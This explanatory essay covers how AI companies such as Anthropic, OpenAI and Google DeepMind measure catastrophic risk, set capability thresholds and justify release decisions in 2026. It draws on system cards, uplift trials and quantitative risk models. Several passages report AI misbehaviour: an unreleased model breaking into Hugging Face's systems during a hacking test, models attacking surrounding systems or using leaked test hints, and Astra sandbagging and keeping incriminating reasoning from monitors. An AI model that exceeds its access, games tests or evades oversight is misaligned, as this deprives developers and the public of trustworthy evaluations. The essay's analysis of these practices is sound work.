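# How AI companies should measure risk and set safety standards, and whether experts must explain their decisions publicly

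## What are companies deciding, and what would it mean to explain it?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose systems among the most capable that anyone can currently build. A few companies train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before offering a new model to customers, a company has to judge whether the model could help someone do great harm or could do such harm on its own. The company's own staff run most of the tests, and outside specialists help with some. Executives make the decision, and everyone else learns of it on the day of release or later.

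Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from an international guide to safety standards and applies it to AI. A very small chance of a man-made pandemic can therefore be a bigger risk than a near certainty of bad tax advice.

A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding, judging and reducing severe risks. Anthropic published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023 and keeps a public list of its revisions (Anthropic, 2026). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research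 organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. In 2026, California law began to require large developers to write, follow and publish a framework. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found in February that most risk management of this sort was still voluntary.

### One release, from start to finish

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a successor released in the same way in November, but the example here is the September release.

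Anthropic first had to decide which harms to consider. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the framework in force at the time, deals only with catastrophes and names four threat models. A threat model describes how an AI system could contribute to a particular harm. In the first, a person with an undergraduate science degree uses an AI system to make a known biological or chemical weapon. In the second, a well-funded team uses one in place of a rare specialist to design a new weapon. In the third, an AI system sabotages the people who rely on it. In the fourth, AI speeds up research so much that it upsets international security. Each threat model has a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers further safeguards or a decision.

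Companies differ in which threats they choose to list. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no separate row for cyberattacks, although METR found them among the three threats that companies' frameworks cover most often. Anthropic did test the model's hacking skills at length, and Fable's safeguards restrict them.

Anthropic then tested the model. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the tests over some two hundred pages; a system card is a document published with a model that reports its tests and safeguards. For biology, panels of experts planned attacks with the model's help and scored its uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Five teams that paired biologists with specialists in using AI had sixteen hours to work out how to protect a crop from an engineered fungus. Anthropic also ran automated tests. Much of this work used an earlier version of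 the model with its safeguards removed, because a model that refuses to answer looks less able than it is. Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests of AI research skill, since recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them.

The results were mixed. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had marked as notable. On a test of designing DNA that evades commercial screening, it met every criterion for one pathogen out of ten, and Anthropic doubts that this test measures real danger. The biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time. One chemistry expert gave it 0. In the crop exercise, seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model, and the best team of generalists beat a team of specialists on every measure. Reviewers also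 found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and dose figures that were guesses.

Anthropic had to judge from these results whether the model crossed its risk thresholds. Its three conclusions are defensible, but none follows from the scores alone. On known weapons, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be fully confident either way, and treated the model as over the threshold. On new weapons, it judged the model to be under the threshold because the model rarely had original ideas and its mistakes took an expert to catch, but it applied wider safeguards anyway. On harmful manipulation, a version of the model without safeguards scored inside the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds. The company called that result inconclusive because the test had probably become too easy and used simulated people as its targets.

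Anthropic next had to decide which safeguards would suffice. It relies on classifiers (programs that monitor conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones), checks on who gets an exemption, rewards for people who report ways around the blocks, and security against theft of the model itself. For known biological and chemical weapons, it put the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) at "low, but still not negligible". Stricter safeguards might have lowered that risk further, but they can also block harmless work. Anthropic accepted this in cybersecurity, where it chose a wide margin for its classifiers.

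The last decision was whether to release the model. Under the framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They went ahead with the release even though Anthropic had just raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

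A risk threshold would settle in advance how much risk rules out a release. It is the most risk someone is willing to accept, stated as likelihood and severity. An invented example is at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that kills a thousand people. People easily confuse a risk threshold with a capability threshold, which concerns only what a model can do. A very capable model behind strong safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker one that anybody can misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's original 2023 promise as keeping risks "below acceptable levels", a phrase that presupposes a risk threshold without stating one.

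The system card covers only what the new model changes. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it argues how much risk all its models pose together. The September decision relied on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August. That report's chapter on misalignment is close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The chapter rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The third, which has four supporting claims, is that unnoticed severe misalignment is very unlikely. The seventh is that the company has thought of enough threats. This form is useful because a sceptic who accepts most of the claims can point to the one that fails.

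### Measuring, setting a standard and justifying

The statement "Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold" depends on both a measurement and somebody's choice of where to set the threshold. A company that publishes it is also defending a decision. Arguments about AI safety often go wrong because people confuse measuring risk, setting the threshold and defending the decision.

Measuring a risk is empirical work. It means finding out, for example, how many more novices would succeed with the model than without it, or how often the model's plans contain a fatal error. These questions have right answers, even where nobody can answer them yet, and the answers shouldn't depend on the values of the person asking.

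Setting a standard means choosing how much risk, or how much ability, is too much. The choice depends partly on facts, such as what a safeguard costs and how well it works. But two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about the standard, because one cares more about the medical researchers whom the classifiers lock out and the other cares more about people who never used the product but might die in an attack.

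Justifying a decision means giving someone else the reasons for it. A company can measure risk well and choose sensibly without telling anyone, or it can explain a bad choice fluently.

Established risk management separates measuring risk from setting standards. In the usual sequence, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then estimates likelihood and consequences (risk analysis), and only then compares the estimate with the criteria (risk evaluation). Setting the criteria first guards against people choosing criteria to fit the results.

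A company can change its safety standard without any change in the measured risk from its models, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Earlier versions of its framework committed the company to bring that risk down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The framework now separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do alone, and the company no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard by itself. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace of development.

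In practice, measurements and standards are often hard to separate. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card of the November release. He agreed with Anthropic's verdict on biological weapons and thinks most such verdicts are right. But he objects that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, and he asks what higher score would have counted as crossing the threshold. Anthropic has partly conceded the point. In February, when it ruled out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, it wrote that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

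Anthropic argues in the system card that short automated tests cannot capture how a model performs in months of real laboratory work, so experts also have to weigh factors the scores don't measure. This seems right, and it is a fair reply to Mowshowitz. But the verdict then depends more on the experts' reasoning, so readers who have only the scores cannot check it.

Mowshowitz did object to Anthropic's conclusion that its threshold for automated research had not been met. Anthropic treats that threshold as met if, among other conditions, AI doubles the pace of AI progress. By Mowshowitz's account, METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Some of this dispute is about measurement, since doubling researchers' output need not double the pace of progress, and better data could narrow it. But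 more data will not settle how sure a company should be before acting on an estimate of 1.9 when the threshold is 2, which is a question about standards.

### What a duty to explain would consist of

The demand that experts explain themselves stays vague until somebody fills in who must explain, to whom, what, and when.

The first question is whose explanation is needed. Anthropic's specialists draft the risk assessment, two executives approve it, outside testers contribute findings, and the published text uses "we". An explanation from the company differs from one by the people who scored the tests, who may have disagreed with each other. Outside evaluators are experts too, and may also need to explain their own judgements. METR (2026) tested the November model under an unpaid agreement and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. To its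 credit, METR discloses this at the top of the page, but a reader still cannot tell which sentences changed. The same question applies to officials who make technical judgements about a model.

Different audiences get different versions of a company's explanation. Under Anthropic's framework, at least 200 employees receive the complete risk report. External reviewers get a nearly complete one. The public gets a version with passages cut for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, and the company commits to disclosing every cut. The public version of the September report omits many of the internal measures that were part of the evidence for a central conclusion, that AI had not doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. The public therefore cannot check that part of the argument, though the employees who receive the complete report can. A company can also show a regulator, in confidence,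 material it will not publish.

Experts could be required to disclose their results, their reasons or the record of their deliberation. The virology score of 0.81 is a result. The argument that a model with that score still cannot replace a rare specialist is a reason. The record would include who objected inside the company, what else they proposed and why they were overruled. From here on, "public explanation" means the reasons for a decision, published for people outside the profession, so even a complete table of scores does not count. Anthropic publishes many of its reasons, mostly in language for specialists. The record mostly stays inside the company. Internal criticism of a draft risk report goes to the two executives who approve it, then to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, but the promise to publish covers only the report itself. *Anthropic's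 RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, welcomes the new reports as a gain in transparency but adds that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

Outsiders can still change a decision if the company explains it beforehand. A later explanation only lets them judge it, though a company that expects to be judged may take more care. Anthropic published the system card on the day of release. When it deploys a model only internally between two risk reports, it reviews that decision afterwards, in the next report. External review, in which outsiders publish a judgement of the company's risk analysis, can also come late. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, and says it will try to work towards having them finish before the board looks at it. For now, its framework automatically requires a full external review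 only when the report covers a model over the threshold for automated research and the public version omits a great deal. Anthropic itself judges whether a model has crossed that threshold, and it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require a review of all or part of a risk report, but that review can be private.

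## How do companies measure the danger of a model today?

Companies test what a model can do and infer from the results how dangerous it is. Man-made pandemics and attacks on national infrastructure are too rare for developers to measure danger by counting how often a new model causes them, so they look for the abilities an attacker would need. How much risk a given ability creates is debatable.

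### From a threat to a release decision

The argument starts with a threat model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, advises companies to specify the attacker, the weaknesses the attacker exploits, the stages of the attack and the probable damage. Companies then look for bottlenecks, the stages where help from AI would make the most difference.

OpenAI's testing for biological weapons, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the Astra model on 3 September, follows this pattern. OpenAI calls its capability threshold High, and defines it as meaningful help to a novice in making a known threat. The company supposes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (the know-how people pick up at the bench), so it gives the model four sets of questions about laboratory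 problems. Each set has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI takes as a sign that the model may have reached High. For the virology questions this was 31%, roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile scored, and Astra scored 56%. By OpenAI's count, Astra beat the indicative threshold on three of the four sets, and the company treats it as High.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff send the test results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model crossed a threshold, conclude that it did not, or ask for more research. If the model crossed a threshold, staff also report on the safeguards and the risk that remains. The group then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

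Even good tests give a misleading picture of danger if the threat model is wrong. A model that is excellent at troubleshooting adds a lot of danger if troubleshooting is what stops most would-be attackers, but little if most fail because they cannot obtain materials. Test scores also leave out how many people want to carry out an attack and how many could get past the safeguards, which numerical risk models try to estimate. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) nevertheless counts a model as an acceptable risk if it reaches none of the listed capability levels. This rule is sound only if the list covers the important threats and the tests catch every model that reaches a level.

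### Where three companies draw the line

The companies' thresholds differ in both form and subject. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns new chemical and biological weapons, one of OpenAI's concerns cyberattacks, and one of DeepMind's concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | Ability that meets it | What the company commits to |
|---|---|---|
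| Anthropic: novel weapons | A well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need, and so develop and deploy a new weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Extend its existing protections to the likeliest routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
| OpenAI: High | The model removes a bottleneck on large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before release |
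| OpenAI: Critical | Without human help, the model finds unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and builds working attacks on them; or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified them |
| DeepMind: tracked level | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of an attack with significant but not severe harm | Release outside the company only after a review finds the residual risk acceptable |
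| DeepMind: critical level | The model helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The same review, supported by a safety case, and stronger protection against theft of the model |

All three companies compare the help a model gives with what was available at a fixed point in the past. Anthropic's example is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For biology, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline is stricter than a moving one. If each company compared its new model with its rivals' latest, every release could look harmless even while the industry made attacks steadily easier.

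The wording leaves a lot to judgement, including what counts as "meaningful" help, how many systems are "many" and how well protected a system must be to count as hardened. A commentator objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold for cybersecurity sounded vague and the Critical one extremely high. Astra met the Critical threshold less than a year and a half after OpenAI published it. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, but it writes in its framework that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

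DeepMind added its tracked levels in April 2026 to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, since updated). Its critical levels also have "alert thresholds", which warn that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that this model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, DeepMind studies how close it is to the critical level and plans a response. If DeepMind finds the model still far from that level and the risk acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. A threshold that triggers too early does need to be moved, but the people who respond to the alert also decide where to move it.

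### What each kind of evidence can establish

Benchmarks are sets of questions or tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Companies can run them on every version of a model, and they are good for comparing how capable models are, but much worse for showing what a person could do with one. For example, OpenAI's biology tests for its Critical threshold are very indirect measures of the real danger. In one, the model predicts how mutations affect the function of a well-studied human protein. In another, it predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. OpenAI admits that it is hard to set a pass mark for its newest tests of this kind, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four current tests, which is some reassurance, although the pass marks are informed guesses.

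In red-teaming, experts try to make a model do something dangerous and see how far it gets. Because they can follow whatever works, they find things that a fixed test would miss. For Astra, OpenAI's security staff set the model to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They monitored it for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal defences, and it needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Its attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. A success like this proves that the model has the ability, but a failure would have proved much less, since another week or a better set-up might have changed the outcome. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because OpenAI withheld the product names while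 the flaws might still be open to attack.

Uplift trials compare a group that has access to the model with a group that doesn't. They come closest to measuring what the thresholds for weapons describe, but they are slow and expensive.

Staff surveys are most useful for judging how far a model can automate AI research. A company can ask its researchers how much faster they work with a model, or whether it could replace a colleague. The researchers know the work better than anyone who writes tests, but they work for the company and may misjudge how much the model helps. The laboratory trial described below is a small warning about such misjudgment. Over six weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

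Companies can also watch what happens when people use a model. Google DeepMind may use evidence of its own progress to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. It reasons that outsiders may try harder than it does to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, but are unlikely to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research. For weapons, this evidence would come too late, because it would be an attack. Companies can still learn from accidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a hacking test at the time, and the incident exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's training and testing set-up.

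### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift trial in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups had goals, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included things they did not need, but nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

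Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the individual tasks, the AI group usually did a little better. In growing cells, for example, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have made no difference or even lowered the success rate, but it is unlikely to have tripled it.

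This result is evidence against inferring danger in the laboratory directly from benchmark scores. Leading models were already beating experts on written biology tests. Before the trial, specialists and forecasters with strong records predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish, and both figures were far too high. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

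The trial does not show that current models are harmless. With such low success rates, it was too small to detect a difference reliably. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The models tested are also out of date. Participants started with models from June 2025, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4.1, the last model added to the trial, to Opus 4.6. Newer systems built for biology make fewer of the sequence errors that held participants back.

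The results depend on the users as well as the models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture. More skilled users might have benefited more from AI, although the heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the others. On the other hand, the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. For a company deciding about a model in late 2026, the trial is most useful as a baseline. If the same experiment with a current model produced a success rate of 30% with AI against 7% without it, that would be more alarming than another high benchmark score.

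### What "cannot rule out" meant for Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, tightened protection of the model itself and began to monitor all of Astra's work as an agent for dangerous actions. It also said it would have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

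OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The threshold alone did not cause these delays and the extra computing. The two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have ordered it even without any finding about Astra.

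For a model at the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the work that failed its new security requirements. This follows the rule only if those requirements count as adequate safeguards, or if the rule does not apply to a model that only might be Critical. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and in mid-August it was still working on the revision.

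On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a finding that Astra meets the threshold. It cited the attacks on the browser and the operating system, and a test on recent flaws in which Astra found two that nobody had reported. OpenAI released the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to give defenders wider access later.

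"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence, so a company with poor tests could truthfully say it of a fairly weak model. To say that a model has reached a threshold, someone has to demonstrate the ability. The evidence for Astra is strong on one part of the definition, since the model found unknown flaws in hardened software and exploited them without guidance. It is weaker on another part, which requires the model to do this in many hardened critical systems. When the security company Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI could have read "many" more strictly and left Astra at High. It chose the more cautious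 reading, which seems right, since underrating the model could have done far more harm than overrating it.

Acting on "cannot rule out" is sensible for the same reason, but it gives the public less information. OpenAI's High rating for Astra in biology is still a precaution, which the company writes that further laboratory trials might change. A reader who sees "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology in the same document could easily miss that OpenAI demonstrated the cybersecurity ability but only suspects the biology one. DeepMind uses the weaker standard in one of its definitions. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control.

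Even showing that a model has a dangerous ability does not settle whether to release it. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Among other evidence, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not say what figure would have been too low, so Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic decides by feel applies here too.

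### Why tests lose their value

A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that the test can no longer distinguish between them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, even at the lowest effort setting that OpenAI tried. OpenAI has retired two of the tests it used for the High threshold in cybersecurity because recent models had saturated them. New tests may saturate quickly too. OpenAI used SRE-Bench, in which a model works out how a program functions without seeing its source code, for the first time with Astra, and Astra solved 99.2% of it when given four attempts.

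A test is saturated once every new model gets a perfect score. A perfect score is still evidence that a model is capable, but a saturated test can no longer help show that a model is below a threshold, so the company has to rely on expert opinion or build a harder test.

High scores can also mislead. A model may have seen the answers in its training data. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given, so it used a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore made a second version of the test with 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Some tests also give the answer away by accident. In a biology test on protein binding, the model had to choose among five candidates without being told how many were correct. Some versions of the model worked out that only one was correct because the name of a setting in the test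 software contained "single_true".

A model may score low because testers failed to draw out what it can do, a problem called weak elicitation. Better instructions, extra tools, more time or further training might each raise the score, so OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound. For example, a model may refuse to answer some questions. Astra scored 63% on a set of 60 biology questions, below the mark of 80%, but 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. So one of the three biology marks that Astra beat depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had mistakenly left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering, though it judged that the effect was probably small.

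A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which matters most in tests of behaviour. OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the hacking test behind the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it could not solve the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a big improvement if Astra would behave the same way when it believed nobody was checking. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh it alongside evidence that the model can recognise tests.

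A model can undermine a test of its abilities by sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. Astra can do this without OpenAI's monitors noticing, at least when testers push it to evade them. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, which Astra controls better than its predecessor did, and Astra is less likely to include anything incriminating. Where sandbagging is possible, OpenAI's framework calls for a testing method that overcomes it, or else a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score. Testers can make such an estimate when the model refuses tasks, because they can count the refusals, but deliberate errors are much harder to correct for because they can look exactly like accidental ones.

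## Can the risk itself be expressed as a number?

A test score measures what a model can do, but risk also depends on how many people try to cause harm with the model, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Quantitative risk modelling estimates each of these factors and multiplies the estimates. Analysts in nuclear power and finance have long worked this way, but the practice is new for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) criticises companies' safety frameworks for setting thresholds only for what a model can do.

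### An invented example

In this example with invented figures, criminals without AI make 40 serious attempts a year to shut down hospital computer systems, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $50 million in damage. The expected damage is 40 × 0.02 × $50 million, or $40 million a year. With an AI model, the criminals make 60 attempts a year and 3% succeed, so the expected damage is 60 × 0.03 × $50 million, or $90 million a year. The difference, $50 million a year, is the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds.

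Either the extra attempts or the higher success rate alone would have added $20 million. Together they add $50 million, because the additional attacks also succeed more often. Testing only how well the model hacks would tell a company something about the success rate but not how many attempts to expect.

The 3% success rate would be only an estimate. If the true rate is between 1% and 9%, the expected damage is between $30 million and $270 million. The low end is below the $40 million expected without AI, but that doesn't suggest AI might protect hospitals. The 2% success rate behind the $40 million was also a guess, so an analyst who varies one rate has to vary the other.

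The other inputs are also uncertain. Suppose there could be 30 to 120 attempts, and each success could cost $20 million to $125 million. Multiplying the three lowest values gives $6 million, and multiplying the three highest gives $1.35 billion. That range is too wide if the inputs are unrelated, since all three would rarely be at their lowest or highest together. Analysts therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, favouring values near the middle of its range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the inputs are unrelated, the product has a 90% chance of lying between about $18 million and $440 million.

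An expected value can also hide how bad the worst case is. Roughly two break-ins a year at $50 million each have the same expected cost, about $90 million, as a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $90 billion disaster. Governments have good reason to treat these risks differently, so a modeller should also report the chance that damage exceeds some large amount.

### From a scenario to a figure in six steps

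Murray and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, set out a procedure for doing this with real threats:

1. The modellers choose scenarios. They combine types of attacker, target and method, and keep the most relevant combinations, since nobody can model every attack.
2. They split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each tactic the attack requires, and the damage from a successful attack.
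3. They estimate a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI.
4. They pick indicators, such as benchmark scores, that could show how much a model helps.
5. They ask experts how a given score would change each factor.
6. They fit a probability distribution to each estimate and combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation.

Each estimate consists of a most likely value and a range around it. Few people know both AI and a particular kind of attack well, so the team also explored using language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts. The comparison provides some check on using AI models to estimate how dangerous AI models are.

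The team applied the method to AI-assisted cyberattacks because AI is already raising the risk there and the damage is comparatively easy to count. It modeled separate attack scenarios, measured the harm in dollars, and published the models in a companion paper. Each model turns a benchmark score into a distribution of yearly damage, so a company could state, for example, a 10% chance of losses above some amount. The application shows that people can carry out the method. Murray and colleagues write that it also validates the method, but they acknowledge that there is very little data on harm directly linked to AI, so it is hard to check the totals against real losses.

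The fifth step is the weakest because it requires predicting real-world events from a test score. Experts can misjudge that link badly. Before the laboratory trial with 153 novices, experts greatly overestimated how many participants would finish the core tasks, with or without AI.

Critics can at least check a number. If a modeller predicts that AI will multiply damage by ten, but yearly losses barely change, the prediction was wrong. A forecast of a "significant" increase fits almost any outcome. Forecasts of rarer harms take longer to check. Even at the higher success rate in the hospital example, about one year in six would pass without a successful attack. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk, but it provides little other information.

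Modelling can also show which test to run next. In the hospital example, the highest plausible success rate is nine times the lowest, while the number of attempts varies by a factor of four. An uplift trial would therefore narrow the risk estimate more than a survey of criminals.

Some researchers prefer coarser figures. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), whose work Murray and colleagues summarise, adapted probabilistic risk assessment, a way of tracing how a hazard leads to harm and how likely each route is. They start from a model's capabilities, its knowledge of a field and what it has access to, then trace the routes to harm, including ways that an adversary could make things worse. They calculate likelihood as follows, where the vertical bar means "given that":

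P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Multiplying invented values of 50%, 10% and 2% gives a risk of one in a thousand. To fill in the first term, OpenAI would have had to say how likely it thought it was that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It announced only that it could not rule this out.

Wisakanto and colleagues then place the likelihood and the severity in broad bands, each covering orders of magnitude. This suits the evidence, because the range of $30 million to $270 million in the hospital example already covers almost a factor of ten, so an exact figure would add little. However, a small change near the edge of a band can look like a large one. Murray and colleagues object that the method generates a potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios.

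### What 272 experts believe

Where data are missing, modellers rely on expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates. One form is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method over three rounds in late 2025 with 272 AI experts from around the world. Many of the experts also co-authored the study, and some may work for organisations with an interest in the answers, though the researchers collected responses anonymously and published only totals.

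The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from false information to AI-enabled weapons. For each, they spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they adopt pragmatic safeguards.

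The experts estimated that, if nothing changes, 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Dangerous capabilities had the highest figure in the published ranking of the five most severe risks, at 21.5%. With pragmatic safeguards, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

These figures are alarming, but we can't rely on them much as forecasts. Saeri and colleagues describe them as averages of the experts' beliefs, not as frequencies checked against events. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, so the true risk could lie well outside it. The 10% threshold is also arbitrary, and the researchers warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it.

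The definition of catastrophe matters a great deal. If a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion are equally bad, each death counts as $100,000. One expert might answer "catastrophic" because they expect a huge financial loss, and another because they expect a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent. They also had no suitable scale for one of the 24 risks, harm to AI systems themselves, and several experts said their answers reflected confusion about the question.

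Readers also can't add the figures up. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, it would be 10%. The risks do overlap, since a biological weapon made with AI would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, but nobody asked the experts how much.

The study is more useful for comparisons, because the same people used the same scale for both scenarios and an error in the scale should affect both similarly. The drop from 18 to five in the number of risks above 10% is decent evidence that the panel thinks ordinary safeguards would help. But even the ranking needs care, because dangerous capabilities and competition between developers have the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, and their intervals for catastrophic harm overlap.

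### Anthropic's multiplication without numbers

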